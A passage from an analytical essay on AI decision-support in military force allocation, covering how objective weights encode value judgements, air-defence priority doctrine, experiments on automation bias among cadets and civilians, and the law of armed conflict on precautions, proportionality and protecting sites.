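An objective without weights still contains a value judgement. If it counts only the survival of all four buildings, losing one is as bad as losing them all. That might be right for four interdependent parts of a power system, but it would make little sense for four apartment blocks.

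Protecting the worst-off building also has a drawback. Suppose three teams had only a 5% chance of holding a building, while four had an 80% chance. The equal split would then save 0.2 buildings on average, while sacrificing one building would save 2.4. Software designed only to maximize the worst-protected building's chance would still choose the equal split, losing more than two additional buildings on average to keep a 5% chance for the fourth.

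The case for the equal split is stronger when the chances are 0.5 and 0.8. The people in the fourth building have an even chance under the equal split and none under the other plan, and they might fairly ask why they should bear the whole risk. The people in the other three could reply that the equal split puts them in greater danger. Arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement, and in practice whoever chooses what the software maximises decides it.

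### Weights and fixed rules

A commander who wants to keep a hospital guarded can raise its weight in the software or impose a fixed rule that it always gets four teams. Norkin's model allows such rules in the form of a minimum probability that any plan must meet, because a plan can have a good average result and still leave the most important target unhit. His paper extends the idea to the risk of losing a protected site.

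Suppose the hospital's weight is 0.5 and the enemy attacks all four buildings. Without a rule, the software leaves the hospital unguarded and the weighted total is 2.4. With the rule, the hospital and two ordinary buildings get four teams each, and the third ordinary building is unguarded. The hospital contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the two guarded ordinary buildings contribute 1.6, so the total falls to 2.0.

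The rule lowers the weighted total by 0.4, but only because the hospital counts for half. If each building counts as one, both plans save 2.4 buildings on average. A commander who imposes the rule may do so because he rejects the hospital's weight. It would be more useful for the software to show him which building loses its guards because of the rule. A warning that the rule reduces the plan's effectiveness by a sixth would mislead him.

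In this case, raising the hospital's weight above 1 would produce the same plan as the fixed rule, but the plans can differ when the forecast changes. Suppose the hospital's weight is 2, and the enemy is certain to attack the other three buildings but has only a 40% chance of attacking the hospital. The software multiplies 2 by 0.4, gets 0.8 and leaves the hospital empty. Under the fixed rule, the four teams would stay there.

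A rule that the hospital must be guarded protects it even if the forecast is wrong or the enemy has made an attack there look unlikely. But the rule may also keep four teams at a building nobody attacks while another falls. Giving the hospital a weight instead lets the software respond to new information, though that information may turn out to be wrong.

Rules can also conflict. If every building must have at least a 0.8 chance of surviving, the commander needs 16 teams but has only 12. No plan satisfies the rules, so someone has to relax one. This failure can be useful, because a commander who learns that his orders are impossible to meet has a reason to go back to his superiors. A weighted sum, by contrast, always produces an answer, even when there are far too few troops.

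### How air defenders set priorities

Air defence forces must make such choices whenever an enemy fires more missiles than they can intercept. In the United States, planners first rank the places that need protection from air and missile attack in a critical asset list, which the joint force commander approves. A shorter defended asset list then names those that the available forces can defend. The places that appear only on the first list are those that the commander considered important but left without this protection.

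US air defence doctrine has also allowed civil authorities to nominate sites for defence because of their political, religious, ethnic or historical importance. Defending these sites may not help the military operation, so officials at the highest levels decide how they rank against military assets. A company commander whose list includes a shrine and a radio mast should not have to rank them under fire.

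The U.S. Army (2020) explains in its field manual on air and missile defence how these priorities affect the firing of interceptors. Operators or their systems first work out an incoming missile's target and where and when it will land. They then decide how to fire based on the priority of the defended assets and the number of interceptors relative to attackers. For example, a Patriot unit facing a massed raid may plan two shots at a ballistic missile, one after the other, but give up the second if it needs that interceptor for a higher-priority threat.

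If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, firing one instead of two lowers the chance of stopping it from 96% to 80%. The site is still defended, but perhaps less well than its commander expected. An adviser could likewise recommend removing some of the guards from a building several times during a battle without ever proposing to abandon it.

Defenders can save interceptors if they have time to fire once, check the result and fire again only after a miss. At the same 0.8 chance of a hit, this uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per attacker, compared with two if they fire both together, and stops the attacker equally often. According to the Army manual, operators fire two at nearly the same time when they have no time to check. Too little time can therefore leave defenders short of interceptors.

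In Hosein and Athans's standard case, 200 interceptors are enough to defend all ten sites. As the stock falls towards 100, each drop of 20 leaves another site undefended. Planners could run this calculation before a battle and tell their superiors which site the next shortage would expose.

Israel's Iron Dome system, which intercepts short-range rockets, follows a simpler policy. Its radar tracks each rocket and its computer forecasts where the rocket will land. If the forecast is open ground, the system does not fire, which saves the interceptor for a rocket heading towards a populated area. This is equivalent to giving open ground a weight of zero in the assignment problem.

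This policy differs from giving up one of four occupied buildings because nobody should be where the rocket lands. But it depends on an up-to-date map, so whoever maintains the map in effect decides whether people camping in a field get an interceptor. If the rockets heading for populated areas outnumber the interceptors, the policy is no longer enough, and the defenders face the same choice as the company commander.

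### Who chooses each input

The weights, the objective and the enemy forecast are separate choices, and an inquiry can ask who made each one. In the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, the air commander defines how much risk to accept, while intelligence work before the operation is meant to identify the enemy's most likely course of action. An AI adviser can make these choices harder to separate by combining a commander's priorities, a developer's objective and an automated forecast in one recommended plan.

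These choices also need different kinds of scrutiny. Reviewers can compare forecasts with what the enemy did, at least over many battles. They can check the survival chances in the same way, and developers can test those in simulations and exercises. But reviewers can't learn from a battle whether a hospital should have had a weight of 0.9, or whether saving the most buildings was a better aim than giving each one a chance of surviving. Those are judgements, and the people who make them need the authority to do so and reasons they can defend. Someone has to set the weights before the software can rank any plan.

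An inquiry cannot tell from the plan alone which choice led to it. Suppose an adviser leaves the hospital unprotected. Someone may have given the hospital a weight of 0.9 while the forecast treated an attack on it as certain, or all four buildings may have had equal weight while the forecast put the chance of an attack on the hospital at 90%. If the enemy is certain to attack the other three, both sets of inputs lead to the same plan with the same scores. The inquiry should question whoever set the weight in the first case and whoever produced the forecast in the second, but it can tell the two cases apart only if the system kept a record of its inputs.

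Language models make the objective harder to trace. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a language model assigns ten interceptors to ten incoming targets that threaten three assets. Its prompt contains distances, closing speeds, threat levels and a priority for each asset, along with the instruction to "protect high-priority assets by assigning interceptors to incoming targets". The developer who wrote that instruction left part of the objective open, because it does not specify whether saving two assets of middling priority is better than saving one of high priority. A reviewer could find the answer in a conventional program's formula, but the developer would have to run the language model on many such cases to find out how it chooses.

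## How commanders respond to a machine's recommendation

When an AI adviser proposes leaving a building unguarded, the guards stay until the commander orders them to leave. His response depends on the quality of the plan, but also on which options the screen shows him, how sure he is of his own view, and how long he has to decide, which may be only a minute or two. Researchers have run several experiments on how people respond to machine advice in military settings. Most of these experiments tested cadets, students or members of the public on questions with a right answer, so only some of the findings apply to a commander choosing whether to guard a ministry or a clinic.

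### From the screen to the order

In the invented example of 12 teams and four equal buildings, leaving one building unguarded saved an average of 2.4 buildings, and guarding all four equally saved 2.0. There are four ways to leave one building unguarded, and all of them average 2.4, so the equal split can rank no higher than fifth. If the screen shows only the best three plans, they all leave a building unguarded. The commander is then choosing only which building to give up, and he may never consider whether he has to give one up.

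The order of the options could also affect a commander through anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or proposal and adjust it too little. A commander who first sees a plan with no teams at the fourth building might send one back there and consider the problem solved, whereas he might have kept three there if he had started from an equal split.

In the main experiments on military advice, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and researchers measured how often they gave up that answer. The experiments do not test what happens when an officer sees the software's plan first. He has no earlier answer to compare it with, so the plan may influence him more than the measured rates suggest.

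Commanders may also miss what a display leaves out. DARPA's MDC2 programme (Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control), which ran from 2004 to 2007, offers some indirect evidence. US Army soldiers in mock-up vehicles full of information systems fought simulated battles against military professionals. Kott and colleagues report that commanders and staffs had trouble keeping track of which areas their sensors had covered and when, and commonly failed to notice gaps in the coverage, which made an ambush more likely. A commander with a dozen sites to protect and a battle under way could similarly overlook a building with no guards, particularly if the map marks only where troops are going, although that gap is easier to spot than a patch of ground that no drone has flown over for ten minutes.

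A commander who dislikes a plan may have little time to reject it. Suppose guards need four minutes to reach the fourth building and the attackers will be there in six. The commander has two minutes to reject a plan that leaves the building empty. After that he can still disagree, but the guards will arrive too late. In the RAID games, the software sometimes took as long to produce an estimate as the longest lulls lasted, so a recommendation could arrive with almost no time left to question it.

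In MDC2, more than half of all decisions were about acquiring information, and in many cases the commander concentrated on managing sensors and delegated other tasks. Software that took over part of that work might give the commander more time to consider what each building is for.

Once the commander gives the order, his subordinates have to understand it. MDC2 commanders often assumed that their subordinates knew their intent because everyone could see the same picture, but Kott and colleagues found that the subordinates could not work it out from the screen. A platoon leader who sees no troops at the fourth building cannot tell whether the commander has accepted its loss, plans to cover it by fire or has overlooked it, so he doesn't know whether to raise the alarm.

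### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by moving guards away from a building that the enemy is about to attack. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, for example when a commander overlooks an unguarded building because the software did not flag it.

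The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification.

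Neither term describes an officer who follows advice because his orders require it, as RAID's commanders had to. If a procedure requires soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, *What is Human in Judgment?* attributes the harm to the senior people responsible for the procedure, not to the operator's bias. A log of recommendations and orders would look the same whether the operator was biased or following the procedure, so a reviewer would also need to see the procedure.

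*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In most test rounds, they gave an answer, received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

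Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice relied less on the AI. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice image wrong. These rates count good and bad advice together, so a low rate does not by itself show good judgement.

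The harder rounds increased switching by about three percentage points, but they differed from the easier ones in both the time allowed (seven or ten seconds) and how much of the aircraft was hidden. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of a poor view.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an 8.3% predicted chance of switching to its answer, against 18.2% for the comparison group. These figures are adjusted for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers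 nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group made almost no distinction between the two.

The public sample got only 52% of the practice images right, about the rate expected from guessing, while the cadets got 77% right. Many of the public respondents had little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The comparison between the groups adjusts for this difference in accuracy, but the difference still suggests that skill at the task and resistance to bad advice are hard to separate.

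The article also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure appears to include trials in which people's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. It cannot count only rejections of good advice, because only about half the trials contained correct advice, and people would have had to reject nine out of ten good suggestions.

The aircraft test could not measure errors of omission because respondents who received no suggestion could not revise their answer. These errors matter most for a commander who may not notice an empty building.

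### Advice that people cannot check

People deferred to the machine much more often in a task where they could not recheck the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to play drone operators. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants were told when the robot was introduced that it could be wrong.

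| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

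Uncertainty partly explains these results, but haste does not, because participants could look at the image for as long as they wanted. In the first experiment, people who gave way had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random and gave no evidence that they were right. A commander whose plan happens to match the software's could become more confident in it in the same way.

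The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. So a plain display would probably do little to make a commander more sceptical.

These reversal rates are not directly comparable with the West Point figures. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant, while the West Point rate also includes cases where the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. The difference in tasks probably matters too, since the cadets could compare a wing tip with a guide, while the drone players had to rely on a fading memory.

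Participants in the drone task never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Experience with a reliable system creates a different problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 20 sound recommendations in a row has good reason to trust the next one but has had less practice at catching errors.

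There is little evidence on serving officers. *What is Human in Judgment?*, published in 2026, describes its cadet results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It recommends similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. A captain with ten years' service might be harder to sway than a cadet because he knows the job better, or easier to sway because he has learned to rely on his equipment.

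### The risks of overriding the adviser

The results of MDC2 are a reason for caution about encouraging commanders to overrule the software more often, which is one response to automation bias. Kott and colleagues report that commanders correctly assessed the information available to them only about 60% of the time. Commanders and staffs had the information but dismissed or misread it surprisingly often. A common cause seemed to be belief persistence, in which people hold on to an earlier view after the evidence contradicts it.

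Some commanders overestimated the enemy and slowed their advance to gather more information than they needed. Others underestimated the enemy and made contact before they knew enough. Commanders also thought their information was more complete than it was, and Kott and colleagues suggest that the advanced sensors and displays may have encouraged this.

Consulting colleagues did not reliably help the commander. In one MDC2 experiment, three of seven discussions improved his understanding, two distracted him from something more important, and two reinforced a mistaken view. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a second human opinion can make an error harder to correct.

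The 60% figure comes from experiments with prototype equipment about 20 years ago, and Kott and colleagues do not say how many commanders it covers. It also does not measure how often a commander would be right about a particular building. But it undermines the assumption that an override restores good judgement.

Suppose a commander and his software each predict whether the enemy will attack a particular building. The software is right 80% of the time, the commander 60%, and their errors are independent. In 100 such predictions, they would disagree on average 44 times, with the software right in 32 and the commander in 12. If he overruled the software every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%. Overruling it helps only if he can tell which disagreements are among the 12. He has a better chance when he knows something the software does not, such as a radio report that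 families have just moved into the building.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across many fields. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

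On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

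An armed force that requires a person to give the order cannot use AI alone, so the practical comparison is between a commander with the software and one without it. On average, the result is better with the software. In the hotel-review figures, people who could overrule the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone, but 14 points higher than people without it.

These experiments included doctors, students and paid online workers, and used tasks that researchers could score. The AI systems they tested date from before mid-2023. With better software, a person's involvement would lower accuracy on more tasks.

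Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence in its answer. Designers often propose both as aids to judgement. It may work better to divide the task in advance, so that the software and the person each do the part they are better at. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their combined result was positive but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

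### Advice about which lives or sites count more

A division of that kind is hard to justify for the four buildings, because the outcome of a battle can show whether the software's forecasts were right, but not whether it assigned the right weights. A commander who accepts those weights without thinking has not checked enough, but no experiment could show that his answer was wrong. Researchers can, however, measure how much advice changes people's judgments when it contains no new facts.

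*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 of them worked with a robot adviser on command-and-control exercises, and the other 21 worked with a human adviser. The cadets then faced five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from the deaths of all the soldiers and no civilians (about six million deaths) to the deaths of all the civilians and no soldiers (about four million), with three compromises in between.

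Someone who prefers six million dead soldiers to four million dead civilians values each civilian life at more than 1.5 soldiers' lives. The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which gives every life equal weight, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and the group moved towards accepting more civilian deaths. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. The robot and the human had about the same influence. About two-thirds of the 62 cadets ended with their original choice, and nearly all the rest ended with one that protected civilians more.

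The experiment had no group that chose three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they had to choose again. All the cadets also received the recommendations in the same order, so the strong response to the second could mean that cadets follow the latest advice, or that most of them favoured protecting civilians from the start and took the chance to return to that view. In either case, about half of them changed how they weighed one group's lives against another's even though the facts had stayed the same.

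Statements about simply following the adviser never exceeded 8% of the cadets' responses. Far more cadets gave moral reasons, such as the lower death toll or the innocence of civilians. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." If commanders respond in the same way, a commander asked why he left a building empty may give a sincere reason that does not reveal how much the software influenced him. A record of his view before he saw the recommendation would be better evidence of that influence.

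Other research suggests that the content of the advice matters. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff tested advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to follow a moral rule changed people's choices, while advice to aim for the best overall outcome had little effect. The cadets' response to the first recommendation does not fit this pattern, perhaps because they had worked with their adviser for three months. As with the cadets, AI and human advisers had similar influence in Wolff's study.

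People also make their own judgements about how much each potential loss matters. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) put Air Force cadets and civilian students in a drone simulation without an AI adviser. Participants became less willing to sacrifice one person to save five as that person's social "value" rose, especially in military missions. A commander may therefore resist a plan that exposes a hospital but accept the same plan for a block of flats, even if the software weights the two equally.

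Advice can also change how responsible people feel. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

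The effect could be stronger when a commander leaves a building unprotected, because no one on his side fires. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. A commander who leaves a building unprotected on the software's suggestion could blame the software for the plan and the enemy for the damage. No experiment has tested the two effects together.

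The findings about uncertainty probably carry over to choices between sites. The drone players deferred to the machine most when they were unsure, and they never learned whether they had been right. A commander comparing a clinic with a pumping station is in much the same position.

These error rates do not carry over to choosing how much weight each site should get. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures and the accuracy losses in the drone task all depend on counting wrong answers, which cannot be done for a choice of weights. Practice with feedback can teach a cadet how good he is at recognising aircraft, but nobody can give him equivalent feedback on how much a school should count. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison also cannot establish whether the person or the machine is better at choosing weights, since there is no score to compare them on.

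The case against overriding software is also limited to its forecasts of where the enemy will attack. MDC2 showed that commanders misread the battlefield, which is a reason to take those forecasts seriously. A commander who rejects a plan because he expects the attack elsewhere should therefore be wary of his own confidence. But MDC2 is no evidence that commanders are poor judges of what a hospital is worth, and no experiment has shown that software makes a better judgement when a commander rejects a plan because he thinks the hospital deserves more weight.

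## What the law requires when a site is exposed or damaged

Patients in a clinic can die if a commander shells an enemy mortar beside it or moves its guards away. The law of armed conflict regulates the shelling in detail but places only a few general duties on a commander who moves the guards. Human rights law fills part of that gap, and courts have applied it to several operations in which armed forces failed to protect people.

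The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers wars between states. It defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. A commander who leaves a building empty and uses artillery to keep the enemy out of it is therefore attacking each time the guns fire, even if his orders are to defend. The United States and some other countries have not joined the Protocol, but customary law binds them to many of the same rules. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) cites a finding by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that Articles 57 and 58, on the precautions that attackers and defenders must take, are part of customary law.

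### Rules for the commander's own attacks

Distinction is the rule that a party may direct attacks only at fighters and other military objectives. Article 51 of the Protocol protects civilians and Article 52 protects civilian objects. If an attacker doubts whether a school, house or place of worship is contributing to military action, Article 52 requires him to presume it is not. The United States does not accept this presumption as customary law. In a report on the 1991 Gulf War, it objected that the presumption shifts the burden of establishing a building's use from the defender, who controls the building, to the attacker, who does not.

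The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Suppose an adviser reports a 60% chance that fighters are firing from a school. If that estimate is accurate and the commander attacks ten such schools, he should expect that fighters were not firing from about four of them. Even with a ranked list of targets, he must still decide whether to check again before firing.

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers staff officers as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must give an effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must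 choose the one that endangers civilians least. An AI adviser that ranks targets only by speed could put that target near the bottom.

Proportionality applies to the harm that remains after these precautions. Suppose the commander expects shelling the mortar to kill two people in the clinic, and a reasonable commander would not consider that excessive. If the mortar crew is about to drive off, and waiting ten minutes would spare both people without any military disadvantage, he still has to wait. An adviser that only checks whether expected deaths are below some limit would miss this requirement.

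Hospitals have further protection, which they lose only if the side holding them uses them for acts harmful to the enemy and ignores a warning. Articles 18 and 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which set this rule for civilian hospitals, require the warning to include a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Patients still count in the proportionality assessment after the hospital loses its special protection. A mortar beside a clinic does not remove the clinic's protection, so the commander may aim only at the mortar and must include the expected damage to the clinic in the proportionality assessment.

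### The reasonable commander

The Protocol does not define "excessive" harm or specify how much civilian loss a given military advantage can justify. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded in the same circumstances. When the Yugoslavia tribunal judged the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

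This standard leaves room for disagreement. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh military advantage against civilian injury in the same way, and it expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases. Because the law permits a range of answers, it is hard to justify building a single correct weight into an AI adviser. A commander's sincere belief that the harm was acceptable still does not make an unreasonable attack lawful.

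The standard is based on what the commander could have known beforehand. If the software predicts two deaths and 30 people die, the attack is not necessarily unlawful. Its lawfulness depends on whether a reasonable commander would have relied on the prediction. He would have had good reason not to if his staff had told him that the software's population data predated the arrival of displaced families.

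### Whether software can inform the judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that AI advisers can erode the judgement that proportionality depends on. She worries that they turn a legal and ethical assessment into a calculation, and that their speed and scale encourage commanders to rely on the result. A commander could then order an attack that the algorithm appears to justify but the law forbids. She sees this as the latest step in a longer move towards relying on numbers in warfare, and gives the non-combatant casualty cut-off value as an example.

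A cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs a superior's approval for a strike. It was meant to determine who approves an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. But an officer with a limit of ten may come to see nine deaths as acceptable without asking what the strike would achieve. The US military had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. An AI adviser that shows harm scores below a threshold in green could also lead officers to treat that harm as acceptable, whatever its designers intended.

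The drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues gives Dorsey's concern some support, since participants often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. But they were identifying images, and nobody has measured whether officers judge proportionality worse with software than without it. Officers without software can also fixate on a number, as the cut-off values show.

The opposing view is that software may inform the judgement as long as a person makes it. Dorsey partly agrees, writing that such tools can improve situational awareness and sometimes help prevent violations. She also cites Zhou and Greipl, who write on the ICRC's law and policy blog that AI can provide valuable input to decisions the law requires but should never replace human judgement.

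The two views are closer than they appear, because a proportionality assessment, like a force allocation, combines a forecast with a value judgement. Software with good data may estimate how many people are in the clinic better than a tired officer can. A commander who uses that estimate and then decides himself whether the expected deaths would be excessive exercises the judgement the law requires.

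If the software combines the forecast and the value judgement into a single score and the commander approves whatever scores highest, he is not exercising his own judgement. One way to check is to ask him what advantage he expected, what harm he expected and why he did not consider the harm excessive. If his only answer is that the plan scored 0.82, he has not made the assessment himself. But a fluent answer does not prove that he did, because the cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues gave moral reasons for choices they had changed after hearing advice.

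### Verifying a target with an adviser

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify applies well before a person approves a target. Someone first decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets. Others choose whether to use software or soldiers to find them, and which features to look for. The software then classifies particular objects, and someone has to locate the right one before the attack. A mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians, so Wolf concludes that Article 57 requires feasible precautions at every stage.

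Software that looks for mortar positions by detecting flashes and parked trucks might flag a clinic because its generator and delivery vehicles match those features. The operator could approve the target in good faith, because the mistake was in the choice of features. Errors can also occur when the type of site is classified correctly. NATO did not believe an embassy was a lawful target, but it struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it had misidentified the building.

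Wolf suggests first establishing the false-positive rate, which he defines as the share of proposed targets that are civilian. Halving the rate would remove 20 mistakes from every 200 proposals for a system with a 20% rate, but only one for a system with a 1% rate. The same extra check might therefore be required for the first system but not the second, because an armed force may consider delay, extra staff and missed targets when deciding whether a precaution is "feasible". On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages.

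Stricter settings have a drawback too, because they miss more real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people or objects that match every feature are real targets, but only half of all real targets match every feature. Loosening the requirement finds more enemy positions and puts more civilians at risk. Wolf writes that a commander must quantify and balance these effects, which is the kind of reasoning Dorsey distrusts.

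Both can be right, because developers can measure an error rate in tests but can't use tests to decide how many missed mortars justify a mistaken attack on a home. Wolf also sees no inherent reason for software to make more mistakes than people. If tests show that it makes fewer, using it could itself be a precaution.

### Indirect harm

Under Article 51, a proportionality assessment counts civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects. A power cut does not itself count, but the death of a patient whose ventilator stops as a result does, if the attacker could have expected it. States and lawyers disagree about how remote a consequence must be before the attacker can ignore it. Geairon argues that the attacker must consider indirect, delayed and structural effects.

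Such effects are hard to express as a weight, partly because harm does not grow evenly with the length of a power cut. Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for 24 hours, and a strike on the substation has a 90% chance of cutting its grid power for eight hours and a 10% chance of cutting it for 120 hours. The average cut is 19.2 hours, so software that uses only the average would predict that the hospital never runs out of power. But there is a 10% chance that it has no power for four days.

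The sites' weights also depend on one another. Suppose the hospital has a weight of 1 for the care it provides, the substation has a weight of 0.3 for everything else it powers, and the hospital cannot work for long without the substation. If the substation is destroyed, the loss is 1.3 if the hospital is still standing, because its care is lost too, but only 0.3 if the hospital has already been destroyed. A program that adds up a fixed weight for each surviving building cannot represent this difference.

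Geairon concludes that simulation software raises the level of diligence expected of a commander, although the rules stay the same. Geairon points out that a commander without a simulation could assess a blackout only in general terms, which left him considerable latitude about what he could have foreseen. If software predicts that a hospital will probably lose power for two days, he can hardly claim afterwards that this was unforeseeable. But because wartime data has gaps, he cannot treat the lack of a warning as proof that no harm will follow.

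### When the enemy does the damage

Article 58 of the Protocol sets out a party's duties towards civilians who may suffer from the other side's attacks. "To the maximum extent feasible", parties must endeavour to move civilians under their control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, quoted in *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, the article covers what a power must do in its own territory for its own nationals, or in territory under its control.

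The duty to take "other necessary precautions" is much looser than Article 57. It applies to the parties to the conflict, not to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and it does not mention guards. These precautions could include sentries at a hospital threatened by an armed group, but they could also mean shelters, warnings or help with evacuation.

In some cases the article is a reason to keep troops away, because a platoon preparing to fight from a hospital's grounds puts a military objective near the patients. Article 12 of the Protocol also requires parties, whenever possible, to site medical units where attacks on military objectives will not endanger them. The assignment calculations in the earlier example were based on the assumption that a fourth team always makes a building safer. That may be true for a ministry under assault but false for a hospital whose best protection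 is that the enemy has no lawful reason to fire at it.

Article 57 may also apply to some decisions about allocating forces. Its first paragraph requires constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations". That phrase covers more than attacks and can include troop movements. A lawyer could argue that a commander breaches this duty if he withdraws guards without considering the people they were protecting. Another could reply that "spare" refers to harm from the commander's own operations, and that Article 58 already covers harm from the enemy's. There is no settled case law on commanders who redistribute guards.

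*Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* proposes that the law should develop to demand more of defenders. It argues that as cities grow and soldiers become harder to separate from civilians, what counts as a feasible precaution should expand to include the use of modern technology. On this view, a force with software that can predict which streets will come under fire might have to use it to warn residents. The proposal would place the greatest burden on the best-equipped forces.

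### An occupier's duties

Stricter duties apply when a force occupies enemy territory. Article 43 of the 1907 Hague Regulations requires an occupier to take all measures in its power to restore and ensure, as far as possible, public order and safety. Article 56 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also requires it to maintain hospitals and medical services as fully as its means allow, in cooperation with local authorities.

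These duties can extend to violence by others. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by rebel groups and others in Ituri, a part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo it occupied. An occupying commander who knows that an armed group plans to raid a hospital must therefore try to prevent the raid.

But occupation begins only when a foreign force has actually established its authority over an area. A company that has held four buildings since the morning, with fighting in the next street, may not have done so. Even in occupied territory, the phrase "the means available" lets a force choose between a hospital and a water plant when it has too few troops for both.

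### How courts review planning and resources

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as requiring states to protect people as well as not to kill them unlawfully. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about policing, the Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to life, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that the duty must not impose an impossible burden, since authorities must set priorities with limited resources.

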